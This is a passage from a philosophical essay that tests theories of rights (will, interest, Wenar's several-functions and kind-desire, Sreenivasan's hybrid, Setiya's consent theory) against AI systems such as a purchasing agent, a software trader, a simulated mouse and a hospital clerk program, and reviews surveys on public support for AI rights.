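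Dan can't be sure that the system has no welfare. But even if it can suffer, false stock figures might not hurt it. He would take a greater risk of wronging it by sending it abusive messages on his lunch break, although the policy gives it no right against abuse.

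## Can the way people talk about rights decide whether AI systems have them?

It sounds natural to say that Dan's employer had a right to the true stock figures, and odd to say that the purchasing agent had one. Wenar gives such reactions some weight, because he judges a theory of rights by how well it fits people's ordinary understanding of rights. In 2005, he asked whether a theory agrees with that understanding about which rights exist and what they do for their holders, and in 2013 he applied a similar test to the kind-desire theory. Valentini (2023), in *Rethinking moral claim rights*, quotes him as saying that theorists of rights treat fit with ordinary language as "a primary standard of success".

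The will theory does badly on this test because it implies that a small child has no right against severe abuse. But the test could also count against Wenar's kind-desire theory, which seems to give the purchasing agent a right to the stock figures. If nearly everyone who understood the firm's policy found that absurd, we would have some reason to doubt the theory.

### Analysing a word and defining one

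Suppose the firm's lawyers define a "right" in the purchasing policy as any permission listed in an appendix, and then list the agent's three permissions there. The agent now has three rights under the policy, but this doesn't show whether the permissions were rights already. A philosopher can exclude the agent just as quickly by defining a right as a protection for beings with feelings. Wenar says that anyone may stipulate a meaning in this way, but that doing so takes no effort or argument and isn't analysis.

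He has a particular reason to worry about stipulation, which is that he thinks will and interest theorists have shaped their definitions to suit their moral views. Followers of Kant, who want rights to give everyone an equal domain of freedom, defend the will theory, while people who think that law and morality exist to promote well-being defend the interest theory. The definition then protects the moral view from objections. Someone who believes that children can't have rights by definition won't object to a moral theory that gives them none. Similarly, someone who accepts a definition on which rights require welfare may never ask whether an AI system's authority at work could be a right.

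An analysis of rights can fit ordinary usage without accepting everything people say. Wenar thinks the word "right" is systematically ambiguous, like the word "free", and that speakers who don't notice this make mistakes. For example, someone might hear that Claude has a right to end abusive conversations and infer that users owe it to Claude not to abuse it. The word isn't at fault here, but the inference is mistaken, because the right is a privilege and only a claim would put users under that duty.

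### May a theory correct the way people talk?

Kramer and Steiner think a theory of rights may contradict some of what people say about rights if it has enough other advantages. Steiner had already conceded in 1998, in a passage that Wenar quotes, that both the will theory and the interest theory are counterintuitive in some respects. Kramer accepts that ordinary understandings are an important anchor for a theory of rights. Citing him, Valentini adds that ordinary language is messy, and that moral theory may need to use "right" more strictly than people do in conversation.

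Specialists sometimes correct usage for good reasons. People used to call whales fish, and biologists were right to object, because whales breathe air, suckle their young and descend from land mammals, and classing them as fish made these facts harder to explain. Biologists had a shared purpose that justified the correction, but it is less clear what purpose would justify correcting how people use the word "right".

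Wenar suspects that philosophers usually appeal to strict usage to save a theory from counterexamples, as when Kramer says that, strictly speaking, a judge has no right to sentence criminals. Carl Wellman, another philosopher of rights, uses "right" in a strict sense in which infants have no right against abuse. Each usage suits its author's theory, and they can't both be what "right" strictly means.

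Kramer could reply that separating claims from powers prevents bad inferences, like the one about Claude's users. That is a good reason to say which kind of right we mean, but it doesn't seem to justify denying that a judge has a right to sentence offenders.

Still, Wenar can't accept usage without correction either. People say that ambulances have a right of way, and we saw that the kind-desire theory needs some way to avoid implying that a driver who blocks an ambulance wrongs the vehicle. Michael Green (2026) makes a related point in a Jotwell review of Kramer's 2024 book on rights. He thinks Kramer's theories capture some important everyday patterns in the use of "right", but that this isn't enough reason to accept them. They must also express meaningful concepts, which Green thinks they do.

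### Hart and the animals

Hart relied on ordinary usage too. In *Essays on Bentham* (1982), he called the will theory's denial of rights to animals a "substantial merit", because people did not speak or think of animals as having rights. Wenar remarked in a 2005 footnote that people by then often did, so this feature might seem less of a merit.

The change may have happened because "right" came to mean something broader, in which case Hart described the concept correctly for his time. Or the meaning may have stayed the same while people came to think differently about animals. In that case the concept had always allowed for animal rights, and Hart mistook a common opinion about animals for a feature of the concept. It's hard to tell from what people say which of these happened.

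The way people talk about rights also leaves open which animals have them. According to Green, Kramer counts some animals as possible right-holders but excludes vermin such as cockroaches and tsetse flies. His basic criterion is that a creature can reflect on itself and that furthering its interests is valuable in itself, though he also includes human beings who will never be capable of self-reflection. The way people talk about animals is not enough to work out all of these distinctions.

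If it sounds odd in 2026 to say that a purchasing agent has rights, that is only weak evidence that it has none. It may sound ordinary in 2046, but that wouldn't be strong evidence that it has rights. Campaigners for animals changed people's minds largely by pointing out that animals suffer. People might start to talk about the rights of AI systems for worse reasons, such as companies giving their products friendly names and voices. A company that preferred its customers to think of its product as a tool could discourage such talk.

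Wenar has a good answer to part of this, and it doesn't depend on what people would say about AI systems. His theories derive the conditions for having a right from familiar right-holders, such as sheriffs, parents and children. We can then check whether a new case meets those conditions, even if the result sounds strange. Similarly, someone who has learned how English forms plurals can give the plural of a newly invented word.

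But old usage doesn't always settle new cases. When the computer mouse was introduced, some people used the plural "mice" and others "mouses", and neither group was plainly breaking a rule of English. The word "right" may be similar when applied to AI systems. If every holder of authority we have ever discussed was a person or a group of people, our usage may not settle whether authority is enough for having rights when the holder is neither.

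What people say and do matters more for customary rights, like the diner's right to taste the wine. Suppose office workers came to think that nobody should cancel an AI system's task halfway through without telling it why, and regularly criticised colleagues who did. That might create a customary duty. We would still need a theory to determine whether they owed the explanation to the system or to the people relying on its work.

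### What surveys have asked

Several surveys have asked people about rights for AI. In *Earning Their Rights!*, Schenk and Müller (2025) surveyed a convenience sample and a large random sample from Switzerland about which entities deserve moral rights. They consider both what sort of thing an AI system is (its ontological properties) and its social impact. These are different grounds for a right. Most of us think it would be just as wrong to kick a lazy spaniel as a guide dog, even though the guide dog does more for people. A legislature might still reward useful AI systems with legal rights, and "deserve" can mean either being owed a right because of what one is or earning it by being useful.

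People seem to care whether an AI can feel. *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* reports earlier findings that people show more moral concern for AI when researchers describe it as having feelings, though it was unclear whether this would lead them to support legal protection. Earlier surveys in the United States, Japan, China and Thailand generally found that only a minority favoured any legal rights for robots. Law professors were less willing to support general legal protection for sentient AI than for animals or the environment.

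In 2023, 38% of US adults supported legal rights for sentient AI, and one in five believed some AI systems were already sentient. For *Between Adoption and Doubt*, Schenk, Müller and Keiser (2024) invited every student at the University of Lucerne to take an online survey in May and June 2023, and 440 took part. The students were reluctant to attribute moral rights, moral worth or moral responsibility to AI, although one in five would ask it for moral advice.

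An earlier experiment shows how much answers can depend on the question. Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, asked 1,270 online users about eleven rights that autonomous AI systems and robots might have in the future. These included rights to sue, own assets, enter contracts, choose an occupation, have a nationality and stay alive. On average, participants opposed ten of the eleven and supported only a right against cruel treatment. A smaller survey of 164 people, chosen to represent the US population, gave similar results.

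Lima and colleagues also gave participants short pieces of information meant to correct misconceptions. Support rose for all ten unpopular rights, and for free speech and copyright it could become roughly neutral. Examples of non-humans that already have legal rights, such as companies and the Whanganui River, had the largest effect. If a few minutes' reading can change people's answers this much, it isn't obvious which answers a theory of rights should fit. Wenar would presumably prefer the later answers, since someone who thinks the law gives rights only to human beings is mistaken about how people use the word.

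The support for a right against cruel treatment is also hard to interpret. Darling, the researcher who proposed it, argued that people who are cruel to social robots might become crueller to one another. Anyone who supports the proposal for that reason thinks we have a duty not to torment robots, but needn't think we owe that duty to the robots.

Lima and colleagues worded the rights in three ways. The first avoided the word "right" and mentioned the AI system only as the object of someone else's action, for example by saying that nobody should be able to turn off AI programs. The second made the system the subject of the sentence, and the third said explicitly that it should have a right. For certain rights, the first wording got more support, while the explicit wording produced conflicting attitudes. Perhaps some participants were willing to restrict what people do to AI systems but not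 to say that the systems were owed anything, or perhaps "right" just sounds more political than "should".

### Sensible sentences and true ones

These surveys mostly measure whether people think AI systems should have rights, and the Lucerne survey measured whether students attribute rights to them. Wenar's test depends instead on whether it makes sense to say that an AI system has a right. A sentence can make sense and still be false. "Dogs have a right to vote" is false, but we know what a country would have to do to make it true, whereas we can't say what would make "The number seven has a right to vote" true. A participant who rejects rights for robots might think "Robots have rights" is false, like the sentence about dogs, or makes no sense, like the sentence about the number.

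Most people who oppose AI rights probably understand the idea and reject it, rather than finding it meaningless. It's difficult to oppose paying robots without some idea of what paying them would involve. So surveys that find widespread opposition to AI rights may give mild support to the view that people can talk sensibly about such rights.

Some scholars already talk about AI systems having rights. *Prudential rights for strategically capable AI* examines when it becomes too risky to treat a capable system as a mere tool, even if we aren't convinced that it has moral status. The argument assumes that something could have rights before we settle whether it matters morally. But philosophers and lawyers often give words new uses, and Wenar wants to know how everyone else uses them.

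A better survey for Wenar's purposes would describe the AI purchasing agent's job and ask people whether it sounds right to say that the agent has a right to move a delivery date. It would ask the same about a human buyer and the firm's rubber stamp. Participants would also have to say whether they meant their answers literally, because people also say that an old car deserves a rest without meaning it. If they accepted the sentence for the buyer and the AI agent but not for the stamp, that would support the view that authority can be a right even when its holder has no welfare. If they accepted it only for the human buyer, Wenar might have to add a condition that was easy to miss in his human examples.

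Even then, we couldn't learn from the survey whether a particular system has a particular right. "The agent has a right to raise its own spending limit" makes as much sense as "the agent has a right to move delivery dates". We have to read the firm's policy to find out which is true.

### Is there one concept to analyse?

All this assumes that there is a single concept of a right, or at least of a claim-right, for usage to reveal. Some philosophers think there isn't. Siegfried Van Duffel argued in 2012 that the will and interest theories aren't really rivals, because they describe two kinds of right. As Valentini summarizes his view, the will theory describes the control that a sovereign has, and the interest theory describes a sovereign's protection of somebody's interests.

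Hayward's *On Prepositional Duties* (2013) focuses on the word "to" in "a duty to someone". A debt must be owed to someone, but we can easily understand a duty that is owed to no one, so "to" must add something to the idea of a duty. Will theorists say it adds the other party's control, and interest theorists say it adds the other party's benefit. Hayward argues that which facts need explaining depends on the theory, so the two sides aren't explaining the same facts in different ways. He traces their disagreement to Kant's and Hume's views of duty.

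If Hayward is right, a hybrid theory like Sreenivasan's can't settle the dispute, because it is just one more competitor and there is no neutral way to show that it's better. Hayward thinks we can be sure only that, when we say a duty is "to" someone, something about the duty matters in a way that involves that party. We need moral argument to work out what matters and why.

Valentini imagines a society with a word, "spife", for anything that either scoops liquid food or cuts solid food. Someone who asks for a spife may get a spoon when she wanted a knife. Valentini thinks "claim-right" is a similar word. Sometimes it refers to a person's control over other people's duties, such as the power to demand that they perform them or to seek compensation if they don't. It can also refer to the interests that justify giving somebody such control. When we say that children have a right to education,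 we mean that their interests justify this control, though adults hold it. When Valentini says she has a right to an ugly ornament that her cousin gave her, she means that she holds the control. As with the pen in Cruft's example, her interest is too small to justify it.

Valentini concludes that no definition can cover all the central uses and also pick out one distinctive moral position. Philosophers could stop using the term, or they could treat claim-rights as a family of related things, as "cutlery" covers forks and spoons. They could also dismiss some uses as mistaken, as Kramer and Steiner might, but Valentini doubts that this would settle the debate. We can't judge which theory is right without knowing what we want the concept for.

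Frydrych (2015), in *The Architecture of Rights*, is harsher, calling the theories in this debate "irredeemably flawed, unnecessary, and under-inclusive". Ewers (2025), in *What's Wrong with Bentham's Test?*, explains that Frydrych regards all theories of rights as dubious stipulations, apparently because he doesn't believe that rights have one stable nature or that "right" has one meaning. If Frydrych is right, Wenar's contrast between analysis and stipulation fails, and Wenar's own theories are stipulations too. Ewers is more optimistic, and points out that a theory of rights can be informative even if there are several kinds of right.

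AI systems seem to provide good examples for Valentini. An ordinary adult controls whether other people may touch him, and his own interests justify that control. Control and interests go together so often in human adults that we can easily mistake them for one thing. With AI systems, one party may often have the control while another has the interests that justify it. The purchasing agent's control over delivery dates serves the firm, so the agent would be in something like a parent's position. A guardian's control over distressing tests would serve the system being tested, which would be in something like a child's position.

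However, control and interests are already separate in the cases of human buyers and infants, and we seldom get confused about them. Nearly everyone agrees that the supplier owes the brackets to the firm, not to its human buyer. That would be surprising if "owed to" had no settled meaning. Hayward could answer that this case is easy because the firm both has the final say over the order and benefits from it, so the brackets are owed to the firm under both theories.

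Da Silva's *In Defense of Claim Rights* (2024) replies to Valentini that a theory of what claim-rights are needn't also cover statements about what justifies them. On the account it suggests, someone with a claim-right has a special standing, so if the supplier breaks a duty to the firm, it wrongs the firm in particular and then owes the firm an explanation or compensation. In the case of the brackets, the supplier may send its excuses to the purchasing agent, but on this account it clearly has to satisfy the firm. Hayward might object that "wrongs the firm in particular" only repeats what "owes it to the firm" was supposed to mean.

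For the purchasing agent, we could probably follow Valentini's advice and stop talking about claim-rights. We would instead ask who may move the delivery date, who may sue if the brackets don't arrive, and whose interests these arrangements serve. A manager or a judge would probably need to know nothing else. But suppose a firm torments a system that can suffer. Even if we knew who controls the firm's duty and whose interests justify that control, we might still want to know whether the firm has wronged the system or only done something wrong. Valentini treats that as the same question as whether the system had a claim-right, so giving up the term wouldn't answer it.

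## Do the three theories settle the cases on which the will and interest theories disagree?

Anyone who keeps the term "claim-right" needs a theory of it. Wenar and Sreenivasan both meant their theories to end a stalled debate, largely about parties that have control or benefit but not both. The purchasing agent is a poor test of whether they succeeded, because we don't know what it can choose or feel, and most of the theories have the same implications for a human buyer in its job. Imagined systems are more useful here because we can stipulate what they can choose and feel.

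### Three imagined systems

The trader is a software agent that makes real choices by whatever standard a will theorist sets, but it has no welfare, so even going out of business wouldn't be bad for it. It has no owner and sells translations on an online marketplace whose rules let software hold accounts. A buyer has received a translation and must now pay 40 credits. Under the rules, the trader may cancel the debt, report the buyer if he doesn't pay, and waive the late fee, so it has all three of Hart's powers.

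The simulated mouse has welfare but can't choose. A laboratory built it to test painkillers and copied only the parts of a mouse's brain needed for this. The simulation feels pain when staff send it a certain signal, but it can't understand or decide anything. The law requires staff to end each test within a minute.

The clerk has a recognised role but neither choice nor welfare. It is a program that took over the job of admissions clerk at a hospital, and the hospital kept the job's rules. Surgeons must tell the clerk by noon about any operation they have cancelled, and the clerk must then offer the slot to the patient who needs it most. The program reads patients' notes to work out who that is, but let's suppose this falls short of choosing.

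None of the theories' authors discusses these systems, so the table's verdicts are inferred from the theories' conditions. Except where the table mentions a power, it covers whether the buyer owes the trader the credits, whether the staff owe it to the mouse to stop on time, and whether the surgeons owe the clerk their notices.

| Theory | Trader (chooses, no welfare) | Simulated mouse (welfare, no choice) | Clerk (role only) |
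|---|---|---|---|
| Will theory | Yes, if its control over the debt is its own | No, unless a representative's control counts as the mouse's | No, because it can't choose and can't release the surgeons |
| Interest theory | No, unless being able to choose counts as an interest | Yes, if its welfare matters for its own sake | No, because it has no interests |
| Several-functions theory | Yes for its power to cancel the debt, if it holds that power; yes for the credits, if the buyer owes them to it | Yes, if the staff owe it the duty | Yes for its power to offer slots, if it can hold one; no answer about the notices |
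| Hybrid theory | No, because no amount of control is good for it | Yes, if the law arranges control over the duty for the mouse's sake | No, because no amount of control is good for it |
| Kind-desire theory | Yes, if it counts as a seller and so has a reason to want payment | Yes, if simulated mice have reason to want the pain to stop | Yes, if the job gives it a reason to want the notices |

### The trader's 40 credits

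The trader is like Wenar's army captain, whose right to order troops into battle does not benefit him but is easy for will theorists to explain. On the several-functions theory, the trader's power to cancel the debt is a right because the marketplace's rules authorize the trader to use it. On the kind-desire theory, the buyer also owes the trader the credits, because the rules require buyers to pay sellers, sellers as such want to be paid, and the marketplace may properly suspend a buyer who does not pay.

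The hybrid theory gives the opposite answer. Sreenivasan compares the control a party has with the control that would be best for it, and no amount is best for the trader. The theory also requires the match to be by design, so it would not help if every amount matched equally well. Nobody can arrange control for the good of something that has no good, and the marketplace presumably gave sellers these powers to keep business moving.

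So the buyer has a duty to pay, and only the trader can cancel it, yet the buyer doesn't owe the trader anything. The only other party the buyer could owe is the marketplace, but its own rules give it no control over the debt. Sreenivasan is willing to accept duties that people owe to no individual, but his example was the criminal law, and this is harder to believe of a debt, which seems to require a creditor.

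An interest or hybrid theorist could avoid this result by saying that the trader has interests. Wenar points out in a footnote that "interest" can be broad enough to include agency interests, which are interests in having options and choosing between them. If the trader has such interests, it might qualify under both theories, and will and interest theorists would not disagree about it. But serving a being's interests normally makes it better off, and we have stipulated that nothing makes the trader better off.

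Sreenivasan says that will theorists justify giving people control over duties by their interest in autonomous choice. He adds that some will theorists would object to this description, and that he could just as well say that the justification appeals to the value of autonomy. The difference matters little for human beings, since people who lose their autonomy are usually worse off. But if we should respect autonomy even when it does its holder no good, the trader may have a claim that an interest theorist can't explain.

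### The mouse's minute

Will theorists have tried two ways of dealing with beings that can't choose. One, Hillel Steiner's, is to look for somebody else who controls the duty, such as an official who can decide whether to prosecute. Wenar objects that your right not to be tortured would then belong to the district attorney. By the same reasoning, the right to have staff end the test on time would belong to the laboratory's inspector, even though the inspector feels nothing when the test runs over.

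Hart instead allowed, in a footnote, that children have rights which their parents exercise for them. On this view, the inspector could be exercising the mouse's right. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that will theorists struggle to explain, without circularity, what it is to exercise control on another's behalf. Suppose the inspector has powers over both the length of tests and the laboratory's fire exits. We naturally say that she uses the first power for the mouse and the second for the staff. If we know this because we already know whose rights they are, the explanation is circular. If we know it by seeing whose interests the rules serve, we are relying on the interest theory.

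Interest theorists may not all accept the mouse either. The Jotwell review of Kramer's book notes that he requires a right-holder to belong to the class of potential right-holders and to typically benefit from what the duty protects. The mouse easily meets the second condition. But someone who admits living mice to the class might still exclude a simulation of part of a mouse's brain. On Raz's version, the mouse can hold rights as long as its well-being has ultimate value. So two interest theorists could agree about everything the mouse feels and still disagree about whether it can have rights.

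On the hybrid theory, whether the staff owe the duty to the mouse depends on the inspector's powers. If she may let a test overrun only when stopping suddenly would hurt the mouse more, her control is for the mouse's sake, and the staff owe the duty to the mouse. If she may also let a test overrun to save an expensive experiment, they don't owe it to the mouse.

Cruft's chapter *Rights' Elusive Relation to Interests* gives a reason to doubt the hybrid theory here. Cruft argues that Raz's condition is sufficient, though not necessary, for having a right. If the mouse's pain is reason enough to put the staff under a duty, then the mouse has a right that they perform it, no matter who can excuse them from it. Sreenivasan could answer that the law has given the inspector a power she ought not to have, so the mouse keeps a moral claim even though it has no legal one. That answer is reasonable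 if the law is bad, but it doesn't help if the lawmakers were justified in letting her save the experiment, for example because it might lead to a cure for a terrible disease. In that case, it seems more natural to say that she may sometimes override the mouse's claim than that the mouse never had one.

### The clerk's notices

The will and interest theories both imply that the surgeons owe the clerk nothing. The kind-desire theory can imply that they owe it notices of cancelled operations, because the clerk has a duty to fill empty slots and needs the notices to do so. This is the only column in which there could be a claim that will theorists and interest theorists both reject.

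How likely this is depends on what it takes to have a reason to want something. We had to restrict such reasons to things that have welfare or can respond to considerations, since otherwise ambulances would have rights. The clerk has no welfare, so it qualifies only if it can respond to considerations. It may be able to, since it compares patients' notes to decide whose need is greatest. A spreadsheet that just moved the next name to the top of the list would be excluded, as ambulances are.

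Making the clerk program better at responding to considerations would bring it closer to choosing, but it wouldn't bring the kind-desire and will theories into agreement. On the will theory, the clerk has no claim to the notices because it has no power to release the surgeons from their duty. Even a human clerk with the same job would lack that power, and so would have no claim to them.

Child benefit, which many states pay to parents, is a human example that helps us judge which theory is right about roles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that parents may have a right to these payments even though only their children's interests could be enough to justify the state's duty. On the kind-desire theory, a mother has the right because parents, as parents, want the means to look after their children. On the hybrid theory, the child has the claim if the mother controls the payments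 only for the child's sake. Most parents whose money didn't arrive would say that the state owed it to them, which favours the kind-desire theory. But they might accept that the state owed it to their children and that they were entitled to collect it.

That compromise is less attractive for the clerk, because it might be collecting the notices for any of several parties. The hospital needs to use its operating theatres, and somebody on the waiting list needs an operation, though nobody knows who until the clerk has read the notes. The simplest answer is that the surgeons owe the notices to the hospital, which employs them and wrote the policy. The clerk could still have a separate claim, but this answer removes most of the reason for wanting one.

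The clerk's authority to offer slots is easier to classify because it is a single power, like the judge's power to impose mandatory sentences. On the several-functions theory, that power is a right if the clerk can hold a power at all. So we need Wenar's several-functions theory (2005) for the slots and his kind-desire theory (2013) for the notices.

We can also use the clerk and the trader to test Frydrych's claim that the hybrid theory and both of Wenar's theories are versions of the interest theory. If he were right, all three should deny rights to systems that have no interests. The hybrid theory does deny them claims, but Wenar's theories don't, at least as worded, so the classification fits Sreenivasan's theory better than Wenar's.

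### Setiya's theory of consent

In *What is a Right?*, Setiya (2025) argues that natural rights, which people have independently of any law or institution, depend on the reasons that rational consent supplies. Suppose a stranger on a train is sitting on your coat. Normally, his lack of consent would be a reason not to move him. But you have a claim that he get off your coat, and on Setiya's theory this means that his lack of consent is not a reason against making him get up.

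The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a "valid consent" theory. Setiya wants it to explain the Reciprocity Thesis, which says that if you have a moral claim that someone do something, he has no moral claim against your making him do it, other things being equal. He argues that standard will and interest theories can't solve the puzzle this raises. One difficulty for the interest theory is that your interest in an uncrushed coat may be a good reason for the stranger's duty to get up, but it doesn't remove his interest in not being hauled out of his seat.

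We can apply Setiya's formula to the three systems, though the results are again inferences. The debt to the trader falls outside the theory if it exists only under the marketplace's rules. If morality also requires the buyer to pay, we have to ask whether his refusal is a reason for the trader not to take the credits from his account. Here the formula only restates the disagreement about whether he owes the trader anything. Someone who believes he owes the trader the credits will say his refusal isn't a reason, and someone who thinks nobody can owe anything to a system without welfare will say it counts as much as anyone's would.

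The mouse can't compel people to do anything, so there is never a reason for it not to compel them. That isn't enough for having a claim, because stones would then have claims too. What other people may do for the mouse doesn't show that it has a claim either. A colleague may surely pull a technician's hand off the switch without his consent, but a bystander may also pull a vandal's hand away from a painting, which has no rights. If the clerk has a claim, that claim comes from a hospital policy, so a theory of natural rights doesn't apply to it.

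So Setiya's theory changes none of the verdicts, but the Reciprocity Thesis does limit the moral claims that systems have against us when they owe us something. If the trader has accepted an order and the buyer has a moral claim to the translation, then, other things being equal, the trader has no moral claim against the buyer's making it translate, perhaps by altering its code. Other things would not be equal for a human translator, because she has strong claims over her own body and mind. It is much less clear what would protect the trader.

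### Verdicts, explanations and advice

A theory might settle a disputed case by implying a verdict on it, explaining why will and interest theorists disagreed, or guiding what people do. The three later theories differ in how well they do each.

Wenar says that the several-functions theory resolves the standoff because it includes every right that either side recognizes. This settles disagreements about whether something is a right at all, such as the one about the captain, but not disagreements about whose right it is. For example, a will theorist might think that the staff owe punctual tests to the inspector, while an interest theorist thinks that they owe them to the mouse. Wenar could say that the staff owe them to both, but neither side believes that, and in 2005 he had no account of owing with which to persuade them.

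The hybrid theory settles who holds the claim once we know who controls the duty and why. The kind-desire theory settles it once we know the rules and what the members of each kind have reason to want. Steiner remarked in 1998 that theories of rights "don't come cheap", since the will and interest theories both have counterintuitive results, and that no third theory had done better. Wenar replied in 2005 that the several-functions theory did. For AI systems, the hybrid theory implies that the buyer owes the debt to nobody, and the kind-desire theory needs an extra restriction to exclude ambulances. The several-functions theory has fewer drawbacks, but partly because it doesn't address the hardest question.

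Sreenivasan best explains why the older theories disagree. He observes that the clearest examples of claim-rights come from property and contract, where a person who controls a duty usually benefits from controlling it. Will and interest theorists agree about those examples but disagree when control and benefit don't go together, as with a worker who is better off without the power to waive safe conditions. This also explains why they disagree so sharply about the trader and the mouse. AI systems may normally have no welfare at all, which is hard to imagine in a human being.

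The several-functions theory suggests another explanation. Wenar notes that the will theory accounts better for privileges and powers, which concern what the holder may do, while the interest theory accounts better for claims and immunities, which concern what others may do to the holder. Most of what we would say about the trader concerns its own actions, while everything we would say about the mouse concerns how others act. This accurately describes the pattern more than it explains it. A kind-desire theorist can add that sellers and promisees can choose to leave their roles, as a will theorist would expect, whereas a mouse cannot choose to stop being a mouse.

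None of the theories helps people much in deciding what to do. Each theory of claims starts from an existing duty, so the buyer should pay and the staff should stop on time whether or not they owe these things to the systems. Knowing whom they owe can help people work out whom to compensate or ask for a release. But on the hybrid theory, we have to know who can release the staff before we can work out whom they owe, so we can't use the verdict to find out whom to ask for a release.

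Claim-rights may also affect which considerations people are entitled to act on. Raz calls a reason "exclusionary" if it is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a promise to check on someone's houseplants excludes the consideration that you can't be bothered. If the mouse has a claim, perhaps the technician may not even weigh its pain against his wish to finish his coffee. But the law already forbids him to keep the test running for that reason, so he doesn't need a theory of rights to know that he should stop the test.

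Legislators who are deciding whether to give AI systems rights need a different kind of argument. Su and Teo (2026), in *Can AI Agents have Rights?*, examine four. The first extends the reasoning behind agency law to AI agents. The second is that rights and duties could help people sort out responsibility and liability as these agents act more in the world. The third is that AI agents are distinct entities that deserve protection and could improve overall well-being, for example by solving problems that require large groups to coordinate. The fourth is that rights for AI agents could counter the concentration of corporate power. Su and Teo separate these arguments from questions about sentience and consciousness.

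A legislator could accept or reject most of these arguments without choosing between the five theories. To assess the argument about corporate power, for example, she has to know whether a company would lose power if the law gave its agents rights, or would use those rights for itself. Su and Teo also consider the objection that legislators could put AI systems under duties without giving them rights. Whether that would work as well depends on courts and incentives, so no analysis of the word "right" can settle it.

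This fits Wenar's view that conceptual analysis can't resolve the moral dispute behind the debate. But he thinks a good analysis shows what a moral theory has to justify. If authority can be a right without serving its holder, someone who wants to deny the trader all rights can't just point out that it has no welfare, but has to argue that it ought to have no rights.

### What we still have to find out

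Our verdicts about the trader, the mouse and the clerk relied on stipulations about what they could choose and feel, which we would have to find out for a real system. Welfare matters for the interest and hybrid theories, for protective rights on the several-functions theory, and for natural kinds on the kind-desire theory. The ability to choose matters for the will theory and for rights of discretion. The kind-desire theory seems to require that a system without welfare respond to reasons at least to some extent.

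We also have to know who wrote the system's role and for what purpose. This is most obvious on the kind-desire theory, but the several-functions theory depends on what the rules authorize, and the hybrid theory depends on why someone arranged control as they did. Adding questions can make a theory harder to use. Suppose the simulated mouse has a one-in-five chance of feeling pain, and would have a claim on the interest theory if it did. Suppose also that there is an independent, even chance that legislators arranged the inspector's powers for the mouse's sake. On the hybrid theory, the chance that the staff owe the mouse anything is then only one in ten.

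Defenders of all three theories can reply that this is no objection. A definition of murder doesn't settle whether a particular defendant committed it, and a theory of what rights are shouldn't settle whether a simulation feels pain. There are also good reasons for a theory to leave such questions open. Raz says that his definition of a right illuminates a tradition in which people hold incompatible views about which rights there are and why. If a definition settled all their disagreements, it would imply that most of them had misunderstood the word "right".

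The reply is right about pain. Whether the simulated mouse suffers is a question for people who study brains and consciousness. It doesn't depend on any theory of rights, so it would be unfair to blame Sreenivasan for not knowing the answer.

But we could know everything about how the trader works and still not know whether its choices give it interests. Similarly, engineers could explain every step by which the clerk ranks patients without settling whether this amounts to having a reason to want the surgeons' notices. The theories state their conditions in terms of "interest" and "reason to want", and we don't know what these terms mean when applied to something so unlike a person. Learning more about the system wouldn't settle this. Wenar and Sreenivasan could leave the question open because they were writing mainly about human beings and, in Wenar's case, animals, and few people doubt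 that these have interests.

On the kind-desire theory, whoever defines a role may be able to change it for their own benefit. The marketplace can rewrite its rules so that software accounts are no longer "sellers", and the trader may then have no claim to payment for later translations. A human seller could still object to the new terms on the basis of her own interests, but it isn't clear that the trader would have any basis for objecting.
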